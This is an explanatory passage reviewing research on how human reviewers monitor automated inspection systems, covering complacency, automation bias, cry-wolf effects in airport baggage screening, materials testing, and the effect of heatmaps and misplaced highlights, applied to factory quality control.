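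The evidence comes from people's reports of their own thoughts, and a 10% rate is far above what most factories see. If the finding holds up, a dull stream of good parts may cause reviewers to miss defects mainly by letting their minds wander. A reviewer's speed would also be hard to interpret, because people said "nothing there" faster when targets were rare but more slowly when their minds were wandering. A reviewer who spends a long time on each image may not be examining it.

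### Attention goes to the task that needs it

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested what happens when people share a job with an automated system. Their 40 participants ran a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

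For some participants the routine's detection rate stayed the same, either high (about 88%) or low (about 56%). For others it switched between the two levels every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes the groups differed widely in how many of the routine's misses they caught. Participants caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed when its detection rate was constant, and about 82% when the rate kept switching.

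When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks and left only monitoring, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Participants could evidently see the malfunctions, but they missed them when they also had the other tasks, because those needed continual attention and the automated one seemed not to.

The reviewer's other duties are therefore part of the inspection's design. At Silverline, one operator now does the work of a station that used to have three, and if that operator also has to load hoods and clear faults, the job resembles the version of the experiment in which people did badly. Removing those duties would not fully solve the problem. Even the better of the two automation settings in the experiment missed one malfunction in eight, so people had failures to find. A reviewer whose only task is to look for one defect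 in 3,900 passed parts is in much the same position as Mackworth's subjects watching the pointer.

Changes in the machine's reliability probably gave people a reason to keep checking it. This benefit is harder to put to use, because no factory will make its inspection model less accurate for ten minutes at a time.

### Waiting for the alert and obeying it

An automated aid can mislead people by failing to flag a problem or by giving wrong advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students took part, half of them with an automated aid. The aid monitored the system and recommended what to do, and it was very reliable but not perfect. The instruments were always right, so anyone who checked them could catch the aid's mistakes.

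When the aid failed to announce an event, the people using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had only the instruments. Skitka and colleagues call these missed events errors of omission. When the aid recommended a wrong action, people followed the recommendation about 65% of the time even though the instruments contradicted it, which is an error of commission.

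A factory reviewer makes an error of omission by letting through a cracked housing that the model did not flag, and an error of commission by scrapping a good housing because the model flagged it. The remedies may differ, because a reviewer who acts on a wrong flag is at least looking at the part in question.

The aid can still be useful despite these results. *Automation*, a report on a comparison of this kind, found that people with the aid did modestly better on events where it worked properly. If an aid fails to announce 5% of events and lowers its users' accuracy on those by 38 percentage points, as in the experiment, it needs to raise accuracy by only 2 points on the other 95% to keep overall accuracy the same. That is a reasonable trade-off if all events matter equally, but a poor one if the events the aid misses are the dangerous ones.

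### Why experience does not correct the habit

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Like complacency, automation bias can be a failure of attention, when a reviewer stops examining the evidence too early or looks at contradictory evidence without taking it in.

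Their model also explains how the habit grows. How closely a person monitors a system depends on the person's attitude to automation, their workload and how the system has behaved so far. If they check a little less and nothing goes wrong, they learn that this was enough and may check even less next time. Noticing a failure makes them check more, sometimes much more. But a reliable system rarely fails, and people who have stopped checking will miss most of its failures.

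A reviewer's experience is a very weak guide to how good the model is. In the example factory, the model catches 95% of defects, and a reviewer who carefully checks 1,000 passed parts and can spot half of the defects there has an 88% chance of finding none. If the model caught only 80% of defects, that chance would still be about 60%. An attentive reviewer could spend a morning on those parts and be unable to tell which of the two models was running.

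In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers contribute to this problem. They automate a job because they believe a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check the machine's work and take over the cases they could not automate. Mackworth had already shown that people are bad at watching for rare failures. The difficult cases require a skill that the person no longer practices, which becomes a serious problem when review runs for months.

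Bainbridge also argued that if a machine uses more information than a person can follow in the time available, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She was writing about industrial process control, and checking is usually easier in inspection because the reviewer can look at the part or its image. But a reviewer who has only two seconds per image, or who cannot interpret the X-ray data behind a verdict, faces much the same problem.

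### Is it a mistake to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected around 2000 that researchers were calling people complacent without saying how much checking would have been right. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their time, and it is sensible to look less often at the one that seldom fails. Even a person who divides their time perfectly will miss some failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to calculate how often an ideal observer would check and show that the person checked less often.

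The 1993 experiment does not meet this standard, because it measured how many failures people caught and not how often they looked. Its results still partly address the objection. The automation that kept switching performed as well, on average, as the two steady versions taken together, yet people caught far more of its failures. It is hard to see why ideal monitoring would differ so much between the groups. However, the comparison cannot show whether one group looked too little or the other neglected its steering.

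The same reasoning applies to passed parts in a factory. Checking one is worth the cost when

q × h × L > c

where q is the chance that a passed part is defective, h is the chance that the reviewer catches the defect, L is the cost of an escape and c is the cost of one check. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and costs €0.10 in wages, and the reviewer catches half of the defects that the model missed. Among the 97,535 passed parts the reviewer then finds 12.5 defects on average, which works out at about 7,800 checks, or €780, for each one. The next table repeats the calculation for a better and a worse model.

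| Model's true detection rate | Defects among passed parts | Cost per defect found |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | about €3,900 |
| 95% | 25 | about €780 |
| 80% | 100 | about €195 |

If an escape costs €200 to put right, a factory with the 95% model loses money by checking every passed part, so a reviewer who stops checking is acting in the factory's interest. If an escape costs €50,000, checking every passed part saves money even with the 99% model. The objection is therefore right that people should check a better machine less, but how much less depends on what an escape costs.

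Factories rarely know which row of the table applies to them. If an escaped defect costs €500, a factory should check every passed part when the model catches 80% of defects, and none when it catches 95%. To be 95% sure that a model catches at least 95% of defects, the factory has to test it on 59 known defects, and the model has to catch them all. For a detection rate of 99%, the test needs 299 defects. At a prevalence of 0.5%, finding that many means inspecting about 60,000 parts without relying on the model. Even then, the result holds only for the kinds of defect in the test.

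The table also depends on the model's misses being spread evenly, which they seldom are. Suppose a worn tool causes 20 of the 25 missed defects, and all 20 are among 1,000 parts made in one afternoon. Checking those 1,000 parts costs €10 per defect found, while checking the rest costs about €3,900 per defect. It then makes sense to check nearly every part made that afternoon and almost none from the rest of the month. A reviewer who has gradually relaxed because the model is good on average will be least attentive when the tool wears out.

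The reviewer does the work of each check, but the factory or its customer bears the cost of an escaped defect, and the reviewer may never hear about it. A reviewer who checks less can therefore be acting reasonably on what they know and still be checking far too little for the factory. Reviewers can choose how often to look, but they can't simply decide to have a high h, because the rarity of defects and lapses in attention affect what they see when they look.

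So Moray and Inagaki's argument gives good reason not to blame a reviewer for every escape, but much less reason to let reviewers decide how much to check.

### Does this still happen with newer AI?

The classic experiments used simple automated aids, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that automation bias persists with new AI tools, although its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. They cite a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably.

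The finding about effort is directly relevant to inspection screens. Many of them may let a reviewer accept a verdict with one click but require a defect code, a location and a comment to overrule it, so disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, about a third of them in healthcare. They treat complacency and automation bias as the same thing, so their review can't show how the two differ. It reports that people found an AI's misses harder to notice than its false alarms, which fits the older results on omission. It also cites earlier research showing that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, provided that checking is mentally demanding. That qualifies the 1993 finding that people monitored well when monitoring was their only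 task. An X-ray image of a solder joint takes longer to read than a gauge.

In one study, people used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Those who examined the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Warning people that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Supervisors may therefore get reviewers to check more by telling them about the model's errors than by reminding them that they are accountable.

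Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one, on employment decisions, people selectively followed an algorithm's advice when it matched stereotypes they already held. Romeo and Conti searched for papers that mention automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, which probably report bias more often than the field as a whole, so a broader search might have produced a different total.

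A bigger concern is that most of the studies measure the bias by counting how often people agree with a wrong recommendation. Some of those people would have made the same mistake alone, particularly on difficult images, and some would have accepted the same advice from a colleague.

### The same error from a colleague and from an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) compared how teachers review a colleague's grade and an AI system's. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10, telling some that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI system had. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four of five answers right, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so the fair grade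 was easy to work out.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one. The table gives the averages, in points on the ten-point scale.

| Error in the suggested grade | Gap when a colleague gave it | Gap when an AI gave it | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 |

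Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they believed it came from an AI than when they believed it came from a colleague. The difference was 22% of the gap under the colleague label after adjusting for teachers' characteristics and location, and about 14% in the raw averages. The label made no significant difference to how teachers corrected the lenient grade. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41), so on its own it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But when Goulas and colleagues analyzed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors.

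Press accounts have simplified the result. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* opens by saying that people are less likely to correct mistakes they believe an AI made, though in the experiment this was true only of harsh grades. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* gives both results, but says younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge the AI. The paper states these differences more cautiously, because the confidence intervals overlap for some of the comparisons, including the one by age.

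The explanation is also less certain than the main finding. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh grade because they thought the AI was competent, but teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both situations. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

The suggested grade was wrong by 3 points, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it still ended up, on average, 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade. The AI label added at most 0.2 to 0.3 points, so most of the error that remained after review had nothing to do with AI. The teachers probably stayed close to the suggested 5 because it was already on the page, but the experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it cannot show how far off they would have been on their own.

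For inspection, a harsh grade is roughly like a false alarm, and a lenient grade is like a defective part that the model has passed. On that reading, an AI label would make reviewers somewhat more likely to scrap good parts. Lenient errors left the larger gap under both labels, so the equivalent of a passed defect was harder to get people to correct. The analogy is limited because each teacher saw one exercise and had no history with the AI. The experiment therefore measures people's first response to a label, before a long run of correct verdicts has given them any reason to stop checking.

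## Do trained inspectors follow the machine too much or too little?

Trained inspectors both reject correct machine verdicts (under-reliance) and accept wrong ones (over-reliance), sometimes within the same hour. The best evidence comes from airport screeners, who, unlike the Greek teachers, train for the task and are regularly tested on it. In experiments, they dismissed many correct flags and missed most of the well-hidden bombs that the detector had not flagged. Much depends on how often the flags are right and how well the inspector can judge the image without help.

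### Why screeners ignore correct flags

Airport explosives detectors draw a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be explosive. In some countries the screener then decides whether the bag needs a search. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners on a simulation of this job. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A complete bomb has a battery, a detonator and wires that a trained screener can recognize, but a bare explosive often looks like harmless organic material.

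CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss center for security research, describes three detectors that the researchers simulated. The first resembled machines then in use. The second raised fewer false alarms but detected less, and the third represented a machine that airports would switch on for only a quarter of bags. The rates imply that about 9% of the images contained explosives, which is enough to calculate each detector's accuracy.

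| Simulated detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy (calculated) | PPV | Flags that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current type | 86% | 20% | about 81% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 92% | 0.5 | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 88% | 0.3 | 32% |

With the current type of detector, screeners ignored about half of the correct flags on bare explosives. The detector alone caught 86% of these targets, but the flags that screeners accepted covered only about 43%. Even if the screeners had found every bare explosive that the detector missed, the two together would have caught only about 57%. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have had many false alarms start to ignore alarms, including correct ones.

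PPV predicts this behavior better than accuracy because a screener looking at a red frame needs to know how likely that frame is to be right. Accuracy also counts the harmless bags that the detector passed. The two detectors with a PPV of 0.3 differed by about 7 points in accuracy and widely in detection rate, yet screeners accepted nearly the same share of their flags. Acceptance rose by 16 points between the detector with 88% accuracy and the one with 92%. Three detectors are too few to establish an exact relationship, but PPV fits these differences in acceptance much better than accuracy does.

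An acceptance rate close to the PPV does not show whether people judged well. At a PPV of 0.3, a perfect screener would accept only the 30% of flags that are correct. Someone who accepted 30% of flags at random would also match the PPV, but would dismiss 70% of the correct ones. The real screeners performed somewhere between these two cases. They dismissed most of the false alarms and accepted correct flags more often than false ones.

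They also did well on complete bombs. With every detector, they and the detector together caught 79% to 88% of them, even when the detector flagged only 21%. They were more confident about complete bombs than about bare explosives, so the detector's record of false alarms seems to have mattered most when they could not tell from the image whether a flag was right.

In that situation, whether to reject a flagged item depends on costs as well as on the PPV. Rejecting it makes sense when

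PPV × L > (1 − PPV) × S

where L is the cost of an escape and S is the cost of rejecting a good item. If scrapping a good part costs €20 and the PPV is 0.3, a factory should reject flagged parts whenever an escape costs more than about €47. A missed bomb costs incomparably more than a needless search, so a screener who cannot interpret a flagged shape should have the bag searched even if most flags are false. Screeners in the experiment seem to have responded to how often the flags were right and given too little weight to the cost of a miss.

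Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when the PPV is below 0.5, meaning that most alarms are false. For airports, CASRA suggests sending every flagged bag to a second search. This is feasible when the detector flags about 5% of bags, but CASRA considers it impractical at 20%, so the rule is hardest to apply to the detectors that raise the most false alarms.

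### Ignoring flags and accepting passes in the same session

The same team, whose first author publishes as both Hügli and Huegli, later made the bombs harder to see. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022), Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger had 100 professional screeners look for bombs, guns and knives built into laptops and other electrical devices. Some inspected the devices on trays without a detector, some inspected them on trays with one, and others used the detector on devices packed in bags. Each screener saw 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The detector flagged 12 of the bombs and 34 harmless images, so its PPV was 26%.

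The top half of the table shows how screeners responded to the detector's verdicts. The bottom half uses those rates to estimate how many of 100 such bombs each arrangement would catch.

| | Devices on trays | Devices in packed bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags that screeners accepted | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms that screeners accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
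| Caught by the detector alone | 75 | 75 |
| Caught if the screener decides about every image | about 54 | about 39 |
| Caught if staff search everything flagged and the screener checks the rest | about 85 | about 80 |

The average screener accepted about 11 of the 46 flags on trays, close to the 12 that were correct, but only about 7 of those 11 marked a bomb.

Screeners followed the detector too little when it flagged a bag and too much when it passed one, and both errors let bombs through. Both may occur because people are reluctant to stop a bag unless they can see for themselves what is wrong with it. Packing the devices into bags made the bombs harder to see, and both errors became more common. Screeners' ratings of how much they trusted the detector did not predict either error, so asking reviewers how much they trust a system may reveal little about how they use it.

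Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unflagged bombs to over-reliance on the detector. That may be partly true, but a screener who ignored the detector could also have missed them because they were hard to see. Showing the same bombs to people working without a detector would separate the two explanations, but no group inspected packed bags without one. Each screener also saw only four unflagged bombs, so the 60% and 82% figures are based on a small set of images.

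Whatever the reason screeners missed the bombs, the screener and detector together did worse than the detector alone, unlike most of the combinations in the 1993 study that Colin Drury recalls. This happened because screeners could overrule flags that were more reliable than their own judgment. If they couldn't, all 34 false alarms would lead to a search, instead of the 3 or 4 that screeners did not overrule. The estimates of 85 and 80 also assume that a search always finds the bomb if there is one, and that screeners keep checking unflagged images as carefully as before.

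Screeners did much better with easier bombs. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 screeners on ordinary bags. The detector again flagged 75% of the bombs, but this time 60% of its flags were correct. The screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, depending on the group. To reach 90%, they must have accepted at least 87% of the correct flags and found at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed.

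These results slightly overstate how well the screeners did, because the analysis left out seven people with unusually low detection rates. Misplaced frames also led screeners to miss some knives. The flags were more often correct and the bombs were easier to detect, so the comparison with 2022 can't show how much each difference contributed. It does show that trained people can add a lot to a detector when they can recognize the target themselves.

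### Does experience help?

Training makes people better at the task, but it is less clear whether it makes them better at using an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students. Half of each group could use an aid that flagged guns and knives, and they could switch it off at any time. The aid never missed a weapon, but some of its flags were false alarms or marked the wrong object.

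The researchers had expected students to follow the aid more than screeners would, but screeners agreed with more of its flags (76% versus 58%) and more of its passes (96% versus 88%). These figures count agreement whatever the reason for it, so they don't show whether training made people more likely to defer to the aid. The aid never missed a weapon, so every bag it passed was safe. Screeners wrongly stopped 4% of those bags, and students 12%. Screeners may have agreed with more flags because they recognized more weapons.

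The aid improved the students' ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones, but not the screeners'. Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid never used it. The aid still seems to have made screeners more willing to report a weapon. In the bell-curve model, the group averages correspond to detection rates of about 84% with the aid and 76% without it, and false-alarm rates of about 9% and 6%. An airport might welcome that trade-off, but it could probably get much the same effect by telling screeners to be stricter. The experiment could not test what experienced people do when an aid misses something.

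Explaining an aid's weaknesses may not be enough to improve decisions. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues gave 120 students an aid that was right either 72% or 91% of the time. They told half the students that the aid could mistake a harmless object for a weapon of similar shape. Those students took longer to decide but detected no more. Earlier research found that warnings make people check more, but looking longer does not help someone who can't tell a pen from a knife in an X-ray image.

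Experienced radiologists can be misled too. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) and Kunar and colleagues (2017) studied radiologists who searched for breast cancer with software that marked suspicious areas. According to Huegli and colleagues, the radiologists benefited less when the marks were in the wrong place than when they were in the right place, and misplaced marks did more harm than in the 2025 airport experiment. The airport screeners' images were in color, which may have made targets easier to find than in the radiologists' black-and-white images.

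### Following an aid under time pressure

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested the expectation that a reviewer in a hurry would rely more on the aid. The 45 participants had never screened baggage. They had either 5 or 10 seconds per image, and half of the images contained a gun or knife. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, they had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they examined. For half of the experiment, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time.

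People were 88.3% accurate alone and 86.3% accurate with the aid. The entire loss came from harmless bags, where accuracy fell from about 87% to 83%, while detection of weapons stayed at about 90%. The aid's flags were correct 78% of the time, and people seem to have followed the false ones too readily. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, and it fits the pattern that people accept more flags when a high share of them are correct.

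People also uncovered less of the harmless bags when they had the aid. This did little to hurt their performance in this experiment because the aid missed only two weapons per person. That was too few to measure how much harm a shorter search does when the aid misses a weapon.

Time pressure reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mainly because people missed more weapons, but it did not make them depend more on the aid. On a standard measure of how well someone separates dangerous from harmless bags, the aid scored 2.59, people with 10 seconds scored 2.81 and people with 5 seconds scored 1.96. The hurried group could therefore have done better by following the aid more often. How much a reviewer should follow an aid depends on how well they perform under the conditions of the job, so the same person may need to follow it more on a fast line than on a slow one.

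Time pressure also had an effect unrelated to the aid. Most weapons (70%) appeared in the same quarter of the image. People with 5 seconds were about 5 percentage points less accurate when a weapon was somewhere else, while people with 10 seconds were equally accurate wherever it appeared. Similarly, reviewers on a fast line who usually find scratches beside a particular clamp could miss one on the other side of the part.

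### Accepting errors and rejecting correct results in materials testing

The closest industrial evidence comes from non-destructive testing, which looks for cracks and other flaws without damaging the part. In mechanized testing, equipment scans a component and records the data, and an inspector evaluates the recording. Marija Bertović studied the risks of this arrangement for Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) first went through the process step by step and found that failures could occur both while the equipment collected the data and while people evaluated them.

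One of her experiments gave people an automated aid for detecting and sizing defects. Telling them the aid was highly reliable did not change how they rated its performance. They accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct results, so their decisions about defect size were less reliable than the aid's own. Sizing errors can be dangerous because an inspector who finds a crack can still record it as too small to need repair.

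Bertović links people's acceptance of the aid's errors to reduced checking and reluctance to take risks. A cautious person might feel safer agreeing with the aid than overruling it. She suggests that people may have rejected correct results because they misunderstood the task. If so, better instructions could remove much of the under-reliance, and that part of the finding may not apply much to experienced inspectors who know the procedure.

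She also tested whether people try less hard when they share responsibility with someone else. Inspectors who believed that a colleague would repeat their work tried as hard as those working alone. People who checked the work of a supposedly more experienced colleague did better, although she had expected them to do worse. Knowing that someone else has inspected a part does not always make people careless, at least during a single experiment.

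### How much of this applies to a factory?

Targets were far more common in the experiments than defects are in a factory. Weapons or bombs appeared in 50% of the images in the 2019 and 2021 studies, 24% in the 2025 study and 12.5% in the 2022 study. Even real checkpoints have an artificially high rate of about 2% to 4%, because airports insert fake threats into the X-ray images and send testers through with simulated weapons. Factories often have a lower defect rate than that and no such tests.

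Lower prevalence makes the cry-wolf problem worse. The current type of detector in the 2020 experiment had a PPV of 30% when about 9% of images contained explosives. Its PPV would be about 6% at a prevalence of 1.5%, which is realistic for explosives at a checkpoint with fake threats, and about 2% at a prevalence of 0.5%. Better detectors help, but perhaps less than buyers expect. A detector that finds 80% of explosives with 5% false alarms would still have a PPV of only about 20% at a prevalence of 1.5%.

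*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* describes the same problem in US defense and homeland security, where detectors that perform well in testing can raise too many false alarms in operation. It proposes arranging several systems in tiers. In the earlier factory example, the model produces 475 correct flags and 1,990 false alarms. Suppose a second automatic test keeps 95% of the defective parts and clears 90% of the good ones. The reviewer then sees about 451 defective parts and 199 good ones, so PPV rises from 19% to 69%, but the second test wrongly clears about 24 defective parts. The improvement is this large only if the second test does not repeat the model's mistakes, for example because it uses something other than the same photograph.

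The machine's passes are also more reliable in a factory than in the laboratory. In the 2022 experiment, one in 85 unflagged images contained a bomb, whereas in the factory example one in 3,900 passed parts is defective. This difference makes both complacency and the rare-target effect more likely in the factory.

All this suggests that both errors could be more common in a factory. The experiments can't show how large they become over months, because sessions lasted about 60 to 90 minutes. In the 2022 and 2025 experiments, screeners also learned the detector's detection and false-alarm rates beforehand and practiced with feedback on their answers. Many factory reviewers probably have neither advantage.

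The simulated detectors may also make the reviewer's job look easier than it is. In the 2022 and 2025 experiments, experts placed the red frames by hand, so they chose which bombs the detector would miss. A real inspection model tends to miss defects that people also find hard to see.

Some factory reviewers can examine the part itself, unlike screeners at a monitor. If that makes the defects easy to recognize, they may do as well as the screeners in the 2025 experiment. A factory where defects are subtle, false alarms are common and reviewers see only a picture is closer to the 2022 experiment. If reviewers in the earlier example upheld only half of the correct flags, about 260 of the 500 defective parts would escape, compared with 25 if the factory rejected every flagged part.

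## Do scores and highlighted areas on the screen help the reviewer?

Many inspection screens highlight the suspicious area, show a score, or both, to help the reviewer judge whether the model's verdict is right. Highlights have helped people in several experiments, mainly because people who saw one overruled fewer correct flags. But a highlight in the wrong place can lead a reviewer to pass a defective item that the model had caught. There is less evidence that scores help, and some evidence that people follow a wrong verdict more readily when it comes with a score.

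### A heatmap for circuit boards

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of circuit boards. The workers had almost 14 years of experience on average, and each judged the same 200 photographs, 28 of which showed a defective board. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI model's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it was right. About half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the model had detected possible defects.

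The researchers measured performance by balanced accuracy, which gives defective and good boards equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of defective boards rejected + share of good boards approved)

Someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The first two rows of the table give the published results, and the last two follow from them.

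| | Workers with score alone | Workers with score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good boards rejected by mistake | about 5% | about 0.4% | about 1.7% |
| Wrong decisions in 200 boards | about 13 | about 3 | 5 |

In Senoner and colleagues' study, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). It did not slow people down, as both groups took about five seconds per board.

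Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone because they overruled too many of its correct verdicts. They corrected 86% of the model's five errors (two misses and three false alarms), or about four, but also overruled about 13 of its 195 correct verdicts. Workers with the heatmap corrected 97% of the errors and overruled fewer than three correct verdicts. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from overruling fewer correct verdicts. The heatmap group's higher correction rate could easily change with another set of boards, because there were only five errors to correct.

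The heatmap group did not catch a larger share of the defects than the model alone. Its advantage was rejecting fewer good boards, about one in 172 instead of three in 172. If Siemens had automatically rejected every board that scored below 90, it would have caught just as many defects without a reviewer.

Senoner and colleagues expected experts to benefit because they could compare the heatmap with what they knew about the product. But when they repeated the test with online workers who had no such knowledge, the heatmap still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. Much of the benefit may come from knowing where to look.

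The flags in this experiment were also unusually reliable. Defects appeared in 14% of the photographs, and 26 of the model's 29 flags were correct, a PPV of 90%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the same model's PPV would be about 21%. The researchers argue that the high defect rate hardly affected their findings because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison fair, but the heatmap's effect could differ for workers who see about four false alarms for every correct flag.

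### Why radiologists gained less

In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one lesion. Again, everyone saw a score and some also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with both, compared with 82.2% for the model.

The heatmap did not help the radiologists find more lesions. Both groups detected 90.4% of them, far more than the model's 71.4%. The improvement was all on healthy X-rays. Radiologists wrongly marked about 23% of these as showing a lesion, down from about 32%.

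The heatmap did not help the radiologists reject the model's wrong verdicts either. They overruled 57.7% of these without it and 50.8% with it. Each radiologist saw only five wrong verdicts, and Senoner and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference, so the result is better read as a lack of benefit than as proof of harm. The published rates imply that radiologists with the heatmap found about two-thirds or more of the lesions the model had missed, but accepted roughly 60% or more of its false alarms.

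Highlighted areas are easier to verify on a circuit board than on a chest image. If the heatmap marks a spot where a component should be, the worker can compare the board with a reference picture. A radiologist has no picture of the same chest without a lesion, and highlighting a faint shadow may make it look more suspicious. Radiologists also have a reason to accept a doubtful flag, because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Many surface defects are also hard to verify, because the inspector has to judge whether a mark is bad enough to reject the part.

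### A highlight in the wrong place

A model can correctly classify an item as defective and still highlight the wrong spot. The highlight often comes from a separate calculation that estimates which parts of the image influenced the decision, and different methods can produce very different highlights for the same model. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports a test of what happens when the decision is right but the highlight is wrong, using photographs of chocolate moulds.

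Each photograph showed a mould with 81 chocolate bars, and participants had five seconds to decide whether any bar had a fault. They always saw a verdict from a simulated inspection model beforehand. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the model had flagged the mould. The researchers placed the boxes by hand so that they could control how often the model and its highlights were wrong.

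They ran the experiment twice, each time with 30 people, mostly students. The first version had six kinds of fault, from air bubbles to scratches. The second used only fractures, which had been the hardest to see. The boxes reduced the overall error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first version and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. People also decided faster. The table breaks down the error rates by what the model did.

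| What the model did | Share of moulds | Six fault types: no box | Six fault types: box | Fractures only: no box | Fractures only: box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag, box on the fault | 47% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Correct flag, box in the wrong place | 10% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Miss | 10% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| False alarm | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
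| Correct pass | 23% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. People almost never overlooked a fracture when the box was on it. They passed more than half of the faulty moulds when the box was on a sound bar and the fracture was elsewhere, even though they were shown the model's correct prediction of a fault.

Eye tracking in the fracture experiment showed that most people searched beyond a misplaced box but stopped too early. With a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould and looked at the fracture in 54% of trials, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75% when there was no box.

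People seem to have looked in the highlighted box, found nothing wrong there and concluded that the model had raised a false alarm. The bad highlight led them to overrule a correct verdict, so this is a case of under-reliance. Anyone who trusted the model blindly would have rejected the mould and been right.

The same habit worked well when the flag was a false alarm. In the fracture experiment, people checked the box, saw an intact bar and passed the mould about a second sooner, without making more mistakes. But a false alarm and a misplaced highlight look the same on the screen. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to search the rest of the item, which the highlight was supposed to make unnecessary.

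Highlights on good items may mislead reviewers more in other kinds of inspection. Every visible deviation in these moulds was a fault, so a box around a good bar was obviously wrong. On brushed metal, a reviewer could mistake a harmless streak for a scratch because it had a box around it.

### Misplaced frames and missed knives

Professional inspectors are also vulnerable. In the 2025 airport experiment, Huegli and colleagues compared three groups whose detector drew 32 wrong frames each. The frames were all on harmless bags for the first group, all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for the second, and split evenly between the two kinds of bag for the third.

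Screeners missed more knives when some of the frames were misplaced, with a difference of about 8 percentage points between groups. In the group where every wrong frame was misplaced, half of the knives were in bags with a misplaced frame. If these frames affected detection only in those bags, the detection rate for the knives in them fell by roughly 16 points. The frames had less effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape.

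The detector searched only for explosives, but its frames still drew attention away from knives. A factory could have the same problem with a model that looks only for scratches. The reviewer might check the highlighted mark, decide that it is acceptable, and approve a part that is also missing a screw.

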